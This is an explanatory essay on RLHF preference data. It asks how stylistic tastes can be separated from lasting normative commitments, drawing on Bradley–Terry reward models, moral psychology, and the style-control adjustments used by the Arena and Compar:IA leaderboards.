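# Separating passing tastes in style from lasting principles in human preference data

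## What does preference data record, and why might only part of it go out of date?

Preference data records which answers from AI models people chose over others, or how they rated them. Companies that build chat assistants train their models on this data so that the assistants give answers people like better, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF comes late in training, after a model has learned to predict text and then been trained on example conversations until it follows instructions.

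Developers rely on human choices because nobody can write a formula for a good answer. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a core intuition for why the data works so well is that people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one. But the records mix reactions to tone, length and layout with judgements about truth and harm, so a developer who keeps older records has to ask which of the preferences in them still hold.

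### From a choice to a trained assistant

A label is one recorded choice or rating. Usually, a person reads a prompt and two answers side by side, then picks the better one. In one of Lambert's teaching examples, the prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One answer explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones, and the other trails off into "it's basically just physics". The labeller picks the first.

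Professional annotators produce most of the preference labels used to train the best-known assistants. A smaller contract with a data vendor costs around $500,000 and might run for six weeks with weekly deliveries. The buyer and vendor agree on long written instructions beforehand, but the buyer can still expect to discard a good part of the early batches. Other labels come from ordinary users. ChatGPT has shown people two answers and asked which they prefer, and visitors to the public website Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) vote between two anonymous models.

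Preference data records little of what the labeller thought. Anthropic's early interface offered eight grades of preference, but for training the company kept only which answer won. Meta used the strength of preference to train Llama 2 but dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements. Lambert stresses that the winning answer is only better than the alternative on the screen, and that both may be wrong. The data also usually omits the reason for the choice. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) observes that many collection protocols underspecify the criteria for judging, especially when the labellers are experts, and rely on a later model to infer them from the choices.

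That later model is the reward model, which predicts which answers people will prefer. It needs a rule that connects scores to choices, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of the course that accompanies the book, builds it up from a simple ratio. Give each answer a positive strength, and let the chance that A beats B be A's strength divided by the sum of the two. Then write each strength as e raised to a score r, so that the score can be any number at all:

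P(A beats B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A scores 3.2 and B scores 2.2, the difference is 1 and the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to both scores doesn't change the prediction.

To fit the reward model, a developer adds a final layer to a language model so that it outputs a single number, the score. For each label, the training program computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the answer the labeller chose. In the example above, the penalty is 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 1.31 if the labeller chose B. The program adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average penalty, usually in a single pass through the data, because with more passes the model may fit the quirks of the particular labels.

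The assistant then answers a large set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning shifts the assistant towards answers that score higher. Training maximises the average score minus a penalty, β × KL, where KL measures how far the assistant's answers have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalised. Without the penalty, the assistant could more easily exploit the reward model's errors.

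### One label, several reasons

In an invented comparison, someone asks whether it is safe to mix bleach and vinegar to clean a bathroom. Answer A uses 200 words and five bullet points, and correctly says no because the mixture gives off chlorine gas. Answer B is one plain sentence, which wrongly says that the mixture is safe and cleans better than either alone. The labeller picks A.

Suppose a labeller compares two answers to a question about cleaning and prefers answer A. A is true and might keep somebody out of hospital, but it is also longer, has bullet points and looks as if its writer took trouble. A liking for bullet points is a stylistic taste, which is a preference for a manner of answering. The demand that cleaning advice be true and not poison anyone is a normative commitment, which is a standard that a person thinks answers ought to meet whatever anyone happens to like. Both may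 have influenced the labeller, but the dataset records only that A won.

Suppose the reward model scores answers on two measurable features, adding *a* points if an answer is correct and *b* points if it is long and bulleted. If the preferred answer has both features and the rejected one has neither, any values of *a* and *b* that sum to 2 explain the label equally well. But those values can lead to very different predictions for a new pair in which the short answer is correct and the long, bulleted one is wrong.

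| What the model took from the label | *a* | *b* | Chance that A beats B | Chance that short and correct beats long and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| Half and half | 1 | 1 | 88% | 50% |
| Length and bullets only | 0 | 2 | 88% | 12% |

Real reward models seem to start nearer the bottom of this table than they should. *WorldPM* (2025), a study of reward models trained at different scales, found that the models' predictions tracked stylistic features more closely than human choices did. The models learned pairs in which the longer answer had won much faster than pairs in which the shorter one had. This excess reliance on style shrank with more data and larger models.

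Two features is a gross simplification. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, lists helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format and length among the things that one score compresses, along with the labeller's culture and the design of the interface. Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, makes a similar complaint about the question "which is better?" and adds that no number of extra labels could recover what is lost. That seems too strong, at least for the toy case, where a few labels comparing short correct answers with long wrong ones would separate the three rows. Some labels, though, may have no reason behind them to recover. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) sorted conversations by whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about them, and put an exchange that amounted to "How can I help you?" in the implausible group. A labeller still has to answer, and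 the result is a non-attitude, a rating from someone who holds no real view.

### Why stored labels age

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, conclude from votes on unchanged models that labels from different periods reflect different standards. A single person can also change their mind about the same answer within days. Someone who liked a piece of advice on Monday may like it less after trying it. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, point out that developers conventionally ask for feedback during a conversation or straight after it, which captures one moment. They propose asking again once something related has happened in the person's life.

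The models change too. A label only ranks one answer against another, so the same answer can beat a 2023 model's and lose to a 2026 model's even if nobody's taste has changed. Models also write differently from one another, so according to Lambert, labels work best when they compare answers from the model family being trained. Old labels correct mistakes that the new model may no longer make.

Machine translation shows how a preference label can go partly out of date. Translation firms pay people to correct a system's output and keep the corrected texts as examples of what is preferable. When the firms replace the system, the corrections remain tied to the old system's wording. *StalePO* (2026) calls such a dataset stale if, in a non-negligible share of examples, the stored text beats the current system's output on a few dimensions of quality and loses on all the others. However, which part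 of a label goes out of date depends on the current system's weaknesses, and these need not match the division between taste and principle.

Prompts also change as people find new uses for assistants. According to *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), users may prefer brevity in a summary and elaboration in a story. If a dataset was collected when people mostly asked for stories, it will seem to show a general preference for long answers. This will mislead a developer whose users now want summaries, even if the people who made the original choices would make the same ones today.

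### Letting only the style fade

One remedy is to give older labels less weight. *Right Now, Wrong Then* does this for direct preference optimisation, a method that trains the assistant on the pairs themselves with no separate reward model. But this weighting applies to the whole label. If a label's weight halved every year, the bleach comparison would count for an eighth of its original value after three years. The lesson about chlorine gas would lose as much weight as the lesson about bullet points, even though the gas would still be just as poisonous.

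The proposal is therefore to let what a model learned about style fade with time, and keep what it learned about truth and harm. In the toy model, this means shrinking *b* and leaving *a* alone. In the half-and-half row, cutting *b* to a quarter of its value raises the short, correct answer's chance against the long, wrong one from 50% to 68%. In the bottom row, where the model learned only a preference for length from the label, no amount of fading gets the correct answer above 50%, because fading can't add a preference for truth that the model never learned.

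The lasting principle is that answers should be true, but some of the judgments people made by applying it will go out of date. *Right Now, Wrong Then* illustrates changing preferences with the question of how good language models are at mathematics. The right answer in 2020 was wrong by 2025, so a developer who preserved every old judgment about correctness would preserve an answer that is now wrong.

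No researcher appears to have made this exact proposal for preference datasets, but two publications from March 2026 come close. In *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of ways to keep language models up to date, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) suggest storing safety constraints in a model's frozen layers and updating helpfulness preferences in adapters, small add-on modules that a developer can retrain with little compute. They call the design promising but note that no existing method keeps safety norms and helpfulness preferences in separate, identifiable parts. Dividing safety from helpfulness would also leave it unclear where most questions of accuracy belong, and the adapters would change when new data arrives rather than as time passes.

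Cheng's division is closer to the one the proposal needs. Cheng argues that factual errors and safety violations are discrete, checkable and stable, so developers should train against them directly and use ordinary preference learning for the rest, such as tone and creativity. This is a position paper without new experiments, and Cheng uses "stable" to mean that a false statement does not become true in a different context, not that the category stays the same over the years. Cheng also lists failing to follow a requested format as a stable error, which puts one matter of layout on the permanent side of the division.

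Designers of assistants' memories have built something like the proposal, though for facts about one user rather than for training data. *Fortunate Recall* (2026) gives each category of memory its own half-life, 19 days for a user's identity and 6 days for preferences and habits, so after a month an identity item keeps 34% of its weight and a preference keeps 3%. By contrast, *Learning What to Remember* (2026), which sorts memories into "stable" and "temporary", files enduring preferences under "stable", next to identity. *CAPTURE* (2026) uses three layers with three fixed rates of decay. When its developers let the system learn the rates instead, the rates converged towards a single value and performance fell. *CAPTURE* also handles preferences tied to a particular situation, which a two-way split would miss. If a user asks for brevity in a morning team meeting, the system should record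 the request as applying to that meeting instead of shortening every later answer. For agents that keep adapting while they work, *Artificial Id* (2026) states the general principle that some relationships should stay adaptive while hard constraints sit where adaptation can't trade them away.

All of these designs need somebody to decide what goes in which compartment. That decision is harder than the proposal suggests, because the proposal treats three questions as one.

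A feature of an answer can belong to both its style and its substance. *EVALUESTEER* (2025), a test of whether reward models can adapt to different users, separates people's values from four families of style, one of which is confidence. It checks its confident and unconfident answers partly by counting hedges such as "might" and "possibly". Hedging is a feature of style, but removing "possibly" from a doubtful claim also makes an answer less honest.

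*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) describes preferences as layered, from momentary wants through practical goals and personal identity to relatively persistent values, and argues that every layer changes. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that assistants anchored to historical values could slow a society's moral development. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), participants' moral preferences shifted during the study. Some tastes, by contrast, look very durable. Labellers reward answers that flatter or agree with them, and people may well go on enjoying agreement indefinitely.

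Kanwal and Tran find it unclear which layer of preference should have authority over the others, and measuring how fast each layer changes would not settle the question. People could go on liking flattery for centuries without giving an assistant any reason to flatter them. If next year's labellers stopped caring whether cleaning advice was safe, the advice would still have to be safe.

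## Is a principle just a preference that lasts longer?

People's liking for flattery is lasting but isn't a principle, which suggests that principles differ from tastes in something besides how long they last. Philosophers and psychologists have looked for the difference in whether people endorse the preference, whether they hold it from an impartial standpoint, whether they would drop it if the rules changed, and whether they experience it as a question of right and wrong. These criteria overlap, and each seems to misclassify some cases.

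### Endorsed wants and impartial wants

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt separated two levels of desire. Sider's *Frankfurt's Compatibilism* defines a first-order desire as a desire to do something, and a second-order desire as a desire to have a first-order desire. In a second-order volition, the person also wants that first-order desire to be the one that moves them to act. Frankfurt's unwilling addict craves a drug but wants not to act on the craving. The craving may well last longer than the wish to resist it, but Frankfurt would still count that wish as the addict's own.

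A label records which desire prevailed, but not whether the person wanted it to. Suppose two people each prefer an answer that praises their business plan to one that points out its flaw. One is content with the choice, while the other wishes praise didn't influence them so much. The developer receives the same label from both. A developer who uses only these labels is in effect treating every labeller as what Frankfurt called a wanton, someone who doesn't care which of their desires moves them.

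Endorsing a preference doesn't make it a principle. People can wish they liked opera, or short sentences, without thinking that anyone ought to. That wish is itself a preference, so we still need a reason to let it override other preferences. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection to several attempts to repair preference models, including those that use preferences about preferences and those that use preferences "laundered" of bias. Removing bias requires first deciding which conditions distort a choice, and a ranking of options can't settle that.

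The economist John Harsanyi drew a different line, between personal preferences and the ethical preferences that a person forms from an impersonal standpoint. To take up that standpoint, imagine having an equal chance of turning out to be any of the people affected. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, explain the theorem that AI researchers have borrowed from Harsanyi. Suppose that everyone's preferences obey the standard axioms of expected utility, that the AI system's do too, and that everyone shares the same beliefs. Suppose also that the system prefers x to y whenever everyone does. Then its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs:

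U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

The equal chance of being anyone makes the weights equal.

Suppose a breezy answer about medication gives nine readers in ten 1 unit more pleasure than a duller answer would, but misleads the tenth into a mistake that does 20 units of harm. Any of the nine may personally prefer the breezy answer. From Harsanyi's impersonal standpoint, its average effect is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1, so the same reader should ethically prefer the dull one. The two preferences differ even if both are only a minute old. But if the nine enjoyed the breezy answer three times as much, the total would be +0.7 and the ethical preference would flip. Harsanyi's sum therefore lets enough pleasure outweigh safety, which a normative commitment is supposed to rule out.

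Harsanyi's distinction is more useful for deciding what to ask labellers, because the same people can express either kind of preference on the same afternoon, depending on the question. In an example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, a developer asks users whether they would personally enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Those answers may be a fair measure of enjoyment, but if the developer wants a judgement that takes law and morality into account, counting them is the wrong method, and a veto for copyright holders might be better.

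### Would it still be wrong if the teacher allowed it?

From the mid-1970s, the psychologist Elliot Turiel and his followers ran experiments to find the line between moral and conventional rules. They described someone breaking a rule, such as a child hitting another or a pupil talking out of turn, and asked whether the act was wrong and how serious it was. They also asked whether it would still be wrong if the teacher said there was no rule against it, or if it happened in another country, and they asked for the reasons behind each answer.

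People usually said that hitting was serious, and wrong everywhere and whatever the teacher said, because it hurt somebody. They usually said that talking in class was less serious, acceptable in some other places or if the teacher allowed it, and wrong for reasons other than harm. Researchers found much the same pattern in many countries, and in children as young as three and a half.

A developer could ask a labeller whether it would be fine to tell someone that bleach and vinegar mix safely if the company's guidelines allowed it. The labeller would presumably say no, but would of course accept a bulleted answer if the guidelines asked for bullets. Such questions also help identify conventions, which are neither tastes nor principles. If a user asks for a table, replying in prose is a mistake only because the user set that rule, and it stops being a mistake when the user drops it. Cheng's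 list of stable errors includes ignoring a requested format, which is a breach of convention on Turiel's scheme.

Turiel's question about scope can involve time, since researchers in this tradition hold that moral rules also apply to what people did in other periods of history. Whether a rule applies to the past doesn't depend on how long anyone has believed it. Someone who gave up meat last week may think it was wrong to eat it in the Middle Ages, while someone who has driven on the left for sixty years needn't think the French are wrong to drive on the right.

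Nearly all the harmful acts in these experiments were the kind that happen in a schoolyard, even when the participants were imprisoned murderers. In *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007) asked 1,635 adult volunteers recruited online about a wider range of harmful acts. Each volunteer read two versions of a scenario and said whether the act was OK in each. In six sets of scenarios, the versions differed in whether someone in charge had forbidden the act.

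| Harmful act | Said it was OK when not forbidden | Said it was OK when forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Physically abusing commando trainees in mock interrogations | 58% | 9% |
| Hitting | 52% | 14% |
| Spanking a disruptive pupil | 44% | 5% |
| Whipping | 22% | 6% |
| Abusing prisoners | 15% | 1% |
| Pulling hair | 14% | 4% |

Distance in time also mattered. Many of the volunteers asked about whipping a drunken sailor accepted it on a ship 300 years ago but not on one in 2004. Slavery in ancient Greece and Rome was acceptable to 11%, and slavery in the American South to 7%.

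These results contradict the claim that harm reliably produces the whole set of moral answers. They are weaker evidence against the idea that people draw some such distinction, since 86% still rejected hair-pulling when no rule forbade it. Some volunteers may also have treated permission as information, reasonably inferring, for example, that a military command allows rough interrogation in training because it prepares soldiers for capture. The order in which people saw the two versions also affected the answers in most of the scenarios, and Kelly and colleagues weren't sure how to interpret that. Stich, Fessler and Kelly later replied to criticisms by Sousa, Holbrook and Piazza in *On the Morality of Harm*.

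The division also fails in the other direction. Kelly and colleagues cite work by Shaun Nichols on etiquette rules against disgusting behaviour. American children judged breaches of these rules to be serious, wrong everywhere and wrong whatever the authorities said. College students agreed, except that they did not judge the breaches wrong everywhere. In traditional Arab villages in Israel, children asked about calling a teacher by their first name gave most of the answers typical of moral rules. A form of address is almost purely a matter of style, yet these children treated it much as Turiel's participants treated hitting.

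Turiel's questions about seriousness, scope and independence from authority are still worth asking, but a developer should store the answers separately. A single "moral" tag would hide the cases in which only some of the answers indicate a moral judgment.

### Asking people what they hold as moral

*The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) reviews research that lets participants, rather than researchers, decide which issues are moral. Participants rate how much their feelings about an issue are connected to their core moral beliefs, usually on a five-point scale, so the answer is a matter of degree. The same issue can be a preference for one person, a convention for another (such as something their church teaches) and a moral imperative for a third.

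Moral conviction is different from strong feeling. Skitka and colleagues distinguish it from importance and certainty, which sometimes relate to other attitudes and behaviour in the opposite direction from moral conviction. A labeller can loathe bullet points, be certain about it and think it important, and still see it as only a matter of taste. Across 21 issues, stronger moral conviction correlated at 0.50 with seeing one's position as objectively true and at 0.44 with seeing it as universally applicable. It also makes people harder to overrule. When the US Supreme Court decided a case on physician-assisted suicide in 2006, people's moral conviction about the issue was a better predictor of whether they accepted the ruling than their earlier opinion of the Court.

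This research identifies what people hold as a principle, which isn't always what a developer would want to preserve. People with a strong moral stake in an outcome tolerate nearly any means of reaching it, including lying. A labeller with strong convictions about abortion might reward a dishonest answer because it supports their side, and would sincerely report that the choice expressed a core moral belief.

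Attitudes can also move from one category to another. Skitka and colleagues say smoking went from a matter of preference to an increasingly moral one over 50 or 60 years. But they also list resistance to change among the features of moral conviction, so durability may be one of its effects. How stable moral judgements are is an empirical question. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) measured this in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* by asking people about the same dilemmas three times.

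### What if tastes never change?

The proposal to let style fade assumes that tastes are the part of people's preferences that changes. Stigler and Becker (1977) argued the opposite in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*. They compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. When behaviour changes, they argued, economists should look for a change in prices or incomes.

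This works because Stigler and Becker define prices and tastes unusually. In their model, people ultimately want things that they produce from the goods they buy, using their own time and skill. For example, someone who listens to a lot of good music comes to want more of it. Stigler and Becker say this happens because the listener has built up skill, so an hour of listening now yields more appreciation, whereas the usual explanation is that the listener's taste has developed. In their terms, the price of appreciation has fallen, and the listener consumes more of it with the same taste as before.

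They explain fashion in a similar way. People want social distinction from fashionable clothes, and distinction is scarce. When some people gain it by adopting a new style, others lose some of theirs and have to adopt the style too.

Bullet points fit this account fairly well. Suppose readers want signs that an answer took effort, and give *c* points for each unit of apparent effort. Let *q* be the effort that a bulleted layout suggests. The toy reward model's bonus for a long, bulleted answer, *b*, is then *c* × *q*. If *c* is 4 and *q* is 0.5, the bonus is 2, and a bulleted answer beats an equally correct plain one 88% of the time. Once every assistant uses bullets for everything, bullets no longer suggest much effort. If *q* drops to 0.1, the bonus falls to 0.4 and the chance of winning to 60%, although *c* is still 4.

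A developer who only shrank *b* would predict the new votes correctly but would wrongly conclude that readers had lost a taste they still have. The developer would then fail to predict how readers vote on the next layout that looks like hard work.

Stigler and Becker admit that nobody can prove their thesis directly, and ask readers to judge it by its usefulness. An economist who can appeal to enough hidden circumstances can reconcile almost any change in behaviour with a constant taste. Rosenberg (1985), in *Prospects for the Elimination of Tastes from Economics and Ethics*, calls tastes both intractable and indispensable, so the appeal of assuming they are constant is understandable.

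Whether a taste or a principle lasts or expires depends on how generally a developer describes it. For example, the demand for truth can stay the same while the facts change, but a demand for a particular answer expires when that answer stops being true.

### When manner is part of the standard

Another objection is that some matters of manner are already matters of principle. Edelman and colleagues point out that when people bow in greeting or applaud a performance, the practice is what it means to express respect or appreciation in that setting. Someone who asks an assistant how to register a parent's death, and gets accurate instructions with a joke and three exclamation marks, has a complaint that goes beyond taste. The demand for respect can survive as its forms vary by place and change over time, but people always need some form in which to express it.

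In *Beyond ‘Just Style’*, an appendix to the Manning edition of the textbook, Lambert defends style on broader grounds, arguing that it is a lasting source of human value and is bound up with the information itself. The appendix responds to critics who dismissed RLHF as mere style transfer, a superficial change to how a model presents what it already knows. Lambert's example is *Sapiens*, which retold a familiar story and became a bestseller. This is a good reason not to treat style labels as contamination in the data, but it doesn't make any particular style obligatory. A reader may get a great deal from a well-told history and still have no grounds for complaint if the next one is drier.

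Ordinary preference data leaves out grounds for complaint. Edelman and colleagues note that a ranking can't record that someone values honesty *because* it makes trust possible. If one group ranks free speech above content moderation and another does the reverse, the disagreement looks like a difference of taste, even though each side has reasons and expects the other to answer them.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that developers should stop treating preferences as the target. They argue that the usual description of RLHF is wrong even about current practice, because annotators mostly judge things like how well a response follows the instructions or whether it is harmful. The paper calls these goodness-of-a-kind judgements, and a person can make them without personally liking the response they choose. The resulting preferences derive from a standard, and a model can learn an approximation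 of that standard from the labels. The paper argues that the target should instead be standards that suit the system's role, negotiated by the people affected. For a general-purpose assistant, the standard would be the ideal of a good assistant, which respects a user's values without manipulating them and may refuse to help harm other people.

In this scheme, an assistant still has to learn how each user likes to receive answers, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treat this as separate from learning what good assistance is. The principle "Write so that this reader can follow" could still apply even if what readers find easy to follow changed completely.

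Some preference labels are more likely than others to express a standard. Professional annotators work from long instructions, so their choices plausibly express one. A visitor to Arena who votes for the answer they happen to like may not be expressing one. The wording of the question also matters. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) uses the philosophical distinction between thin concepts such as "good", which evaluate with little description, and thick concepts such as "honest" or "cruel", which both evaluate and describe. A label that answers "which is more honest?" therefore includes part of the reason for the choice, unlike one that answers "which is better?"

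A standard can also take priority over the labels that are supposed to reveal it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that if most annotators don't notice certain kinds of discrimination, a model trained on their judgments will almost certainly cause harm. The annotators' agreement wouldn't make the model's output harmless, even if it were unanimous and lasted for decades.

### Lasting and binding are separate properties

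Whether people treat something as a taste or a principle is therefore separate from how long they do so. Some tastes are brief and some last, and the same is true of principles.

| | Lasting | Fading |
|---|---|---|
| **Taste** | Enjoying praise and agreement | Liking bulleted answers while they still look like extra effort |
| **Principle** | Cleaning advice must not poison anyone | Condemning sex outside marriage, in societies that have since largely stopped |

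The phrase "stable normative commitment" makes the bottom right-hand cell easy to forget. *Under renovation* (2025) describes how people have treated sex as morally corrupting, as a private choice and as something to encourage, and traces the disagreement partly to when they lived. Principles can also change much faster. According to *Moral Decision-Making During COVID-19*, an issue can gain moral weight, lose it and gain it again. During the pandemic, people judged harmful outcomes more tolerable if they came from efforts to eliminate the virus. A labeller in 2020 who preferred an answer that scolded someone for visiting friends may have been applying a sincere principle, but might not apply it today.

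For the pandemic, one could fairly say that the real principle, "don't endanger other people", has lasted and only the danger changed. This explanation works less well for sexual morality, because many people thought sex outside marriage was wrong even if it endangered nobody, and their grandchildren don't think so.

How long a standard has lasted is some evidence that it is a principle. Edelman and colleagues cite the philosopher David Velleman's suggestion that values emerge from considerations that remain beneficial across many people, settings and periods, as honesty tends to. On that view, a long history supports a standard only if the standard has done people good, whereas flattery has mainly pleased them. In the model from *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, even a history of doing good is provisional evidence, because the values that serve people best change with their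 circumstances.

We thus call a commitment "stable" if we expect people to judge the same way next year, and "normative" if they believe they are judging how answers ought to be. Neither label establishes that they are right. People who condemned sex outside marriage, for example, firmly believed they were judging how people ought to behave.

The difference affects what a developer should do with old labels. If a reward model is meant to predict next year's votes, the developer should gradually give less weight to labels that reflect the abandoned sexual morality or the taste for bullet points, but keep full weight on those that reflect the liking for flattery. For an assistant that is supposed to give good answers, the developer should remove the preference for flattery, however well it predicts votes.

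## Can recorded votes be divided into a style part and a content part?

Developers have to detect a taste for bullet points in the votes before they can give it less weight. The best-developed methods come from public leaderboards, which rank AI models by how often people prefer their answers. Long, heavily formatted answers might raise a model's rank, so leaderboard operators looked for a way to subtract the effect of presentation.

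### Adding style to the Bradley–Terry model

LMSYS's August 2024 blog post *Does style matter?* introduced style control to the rankings on Chatbot Arena, which the group then ran.

On a leaderboard, each model has one strength, β, for all its answers. The Bradley–Terry model is simplest in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing:

log-odds that A wins = β_A − β_B

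Style control adds a term for each feature of style:

log-odds that A wins = (β_A − β_B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

Each z measures how much the two answers differ in one feature, and each γ measures how strongly that difference is associated with winning. LMSYS used four features: length in tokens (words or pieces of words), list items, headers and bold phrases. A program simultaneously fits all the βs and γs to the votes.

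To get z, LMSYS starts from the relative difference:

(feature of A − feature of B) / (feature of A + feature of B)

A gap of 20 tokens matters more between short answers than between long ones. The relative difference is 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens, but 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500. LMSYS then standardises this difference, so a z of 1 means one standard deviation.

The fitted coefficient for length was 0.249, against 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold. If two models are equally strong, an answer that is one standard deviation longer than the other should win 56% of the time, because 1 / (1 + e^(−0.249)) = 0.56. An answer with one standard deviation more list items should win only 51% of the time.

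For an example with invented answers, suppose one standard deviation of relative difference is 0.25 for length and 0.5 for the other features.

| Feature | Answer A | Answer B | Relative difference | z | γ | Added to A's log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 600 | 200 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.249 | 0.498 |
| List items | 6 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| Headers | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
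| Bold phrases | 9 | 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.019 | 0.019 |

Style adds 0.572 to A's log-odds of winning. If B is stronger by 0.3 apart from style, A's net log-odds are 0.272 and it wins 57% of the time. With equal styles, A would win 43%. If A always has this style advantage, the ordinary ranking will put A above B and the style-controlled ranking will reverse them.

The program can separate a model's strength from its habits only because the habits vary. If A's answers were always three times as long as B's, any division of A's wins between strength and length would fit the votes equally well, as with correctness and length in the bleach example. In practice, the length of A's answers varies, so the program can estimate the effect of length from how often A wins when it writes more or less. It then applies the same γ to the usual differences in length between models, which assumes that extra length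 has the same effect for a model that usually writes long answers as for one that usually writes short ones.

### What style control did to the rankings

In August 2024, style control moved GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th, while the leading version of ChatGPT stayed first. On the hardest prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to a tie for first, and GPT-4o mini fell from 4th to 11th.

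Length had by far the largest coefficient, but it doesn't explain every change in rank. Controlling for length alone raised Claude 3 Opus only from 16th to 14th, while controlling for formatting alone raised it to 8th. The coefficients also depend on which other features are in the fit. Without length, the coefficient for lists was 0.111, more than three times its value when length was included. Long answers tend to have more lists, so when length is left out, the coefficient for lists includes some of the effect of length.

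In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to emoji and tone. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash graded the tone of each model's side of the conversation on a five-level scale from very negative to very positive. Length still had the largest coefficient, at 0.238. The coefficients for tone ranged from −0.043 for negative to 0.029 for very positive, and the emoji coefficient was almost zero. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

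Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. But very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time. Arena suggests this comes from users who ask a chatbot to "roast" them. For those users, a nasty tone is part of what they asked for.

Arena, as the company is now called, publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without style control. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the search leaderboard has used the ordinary Bradley–Terry model by default since August 2025, because style has different effects in search than in ordinary chat. A γ estimated from one kind of task therefore can't safely be treated as a measure of people's taste in general.

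LMArena had promised to add sentiment control to every category soon. Its changelog, which begins in July 2025, has no entry for it, and the data LMArena released that summer in *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* include only token and formatting counts for style control. In May 2026 Arena added two terms for biases in a new batch of votes. One corrects for voters' tendency to favour the answer on the left, and the other for an advantage to models from the company whose model answered the earlier turns of the conversation. The *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival leaderboard, from the data company Scale, that also adjusts for how long an answer takes to load.

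Corrections for position or loading time are hard to object to. Neither is a property of the answer's text, so removing its effect can't remove anything good about what the answer tells the reader. Correcting for length or formatting might, because both are properties of the text.

### A test on 137,000 French votes

Compar:IA is a voting site run by the French government that works much like Arena. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 of its French-language votes, excluding ties, and ranked 116 models. For each vote, they reconstructed the text the user could see at the time. They measured formatting and length, then added readability, sentence structure and variety of vocabulary.

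The table shows how much a model's odds of winning change when its answer has one standard deviation more of a feature. These figures can't be compared directly with LMSYS's, because Zilinskas and colleagues standardised the plain difference between the two answers instead of the relative difference. The last column also comes from a slightly smaller set of votes.

| Feature | Fitted alone | With the other formatting features | With length and language as well |
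|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |

In the full fit, the estimate for lists is statistically indistinguishable from zero, although a test of lists alone would have found a clear preference for them. Answers with many lists also tend to be long and full of bold text, so neither result reliably shows whether French users care about lists. Length raises the odds by 8.3% in the full fit.

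Bold held up better than the other kinds of formatting. So did variety of vocabulary, which the researchers measured as the share of different words in a moving window of 50 words. One standard deviation more variety went with 16.8% higher odds, and the measure was almost unrelated to answer length. It isn't obvious that this is style, though, since an answer can use many different words because its author avoids repetition or because it covers more ground. Leaving out capitalised words, a rough way to exclude names, reduced the figure to 13.3%.

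Bold also mattered much less in longer conversations. In the full fit, it raised the odds by 15.8% when the user voted after a single question and by 3.1% when there had been more than one. The effect of vocabulary variety hardly changed. Users may rely on visible cues until they have seen more of what a model can do. But users choose whether to continue a conversation, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

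The effect on any one vote is small. An 11% increase in odds gives one of two equally strong models a 53% chance of winning. Adding length and language to the formatting model raised the share of votes it classified correctly only from 63.5% to 64.2%. The ranking changes much more, because a model that formats heavily gets the advantage across many votes. With the full adjustment, 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten places. GPT-5.3 rose 43 places, and the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b fell 48.

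Compar:IA's live leaderboard uses different data and a simpler adjustment. In July 2026, turning on its style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. The new order may match what some people already believed about GPT-5.3, but closer agreement with tests that don't depend on votes would be better evidence that the adjustment improves the ranking.

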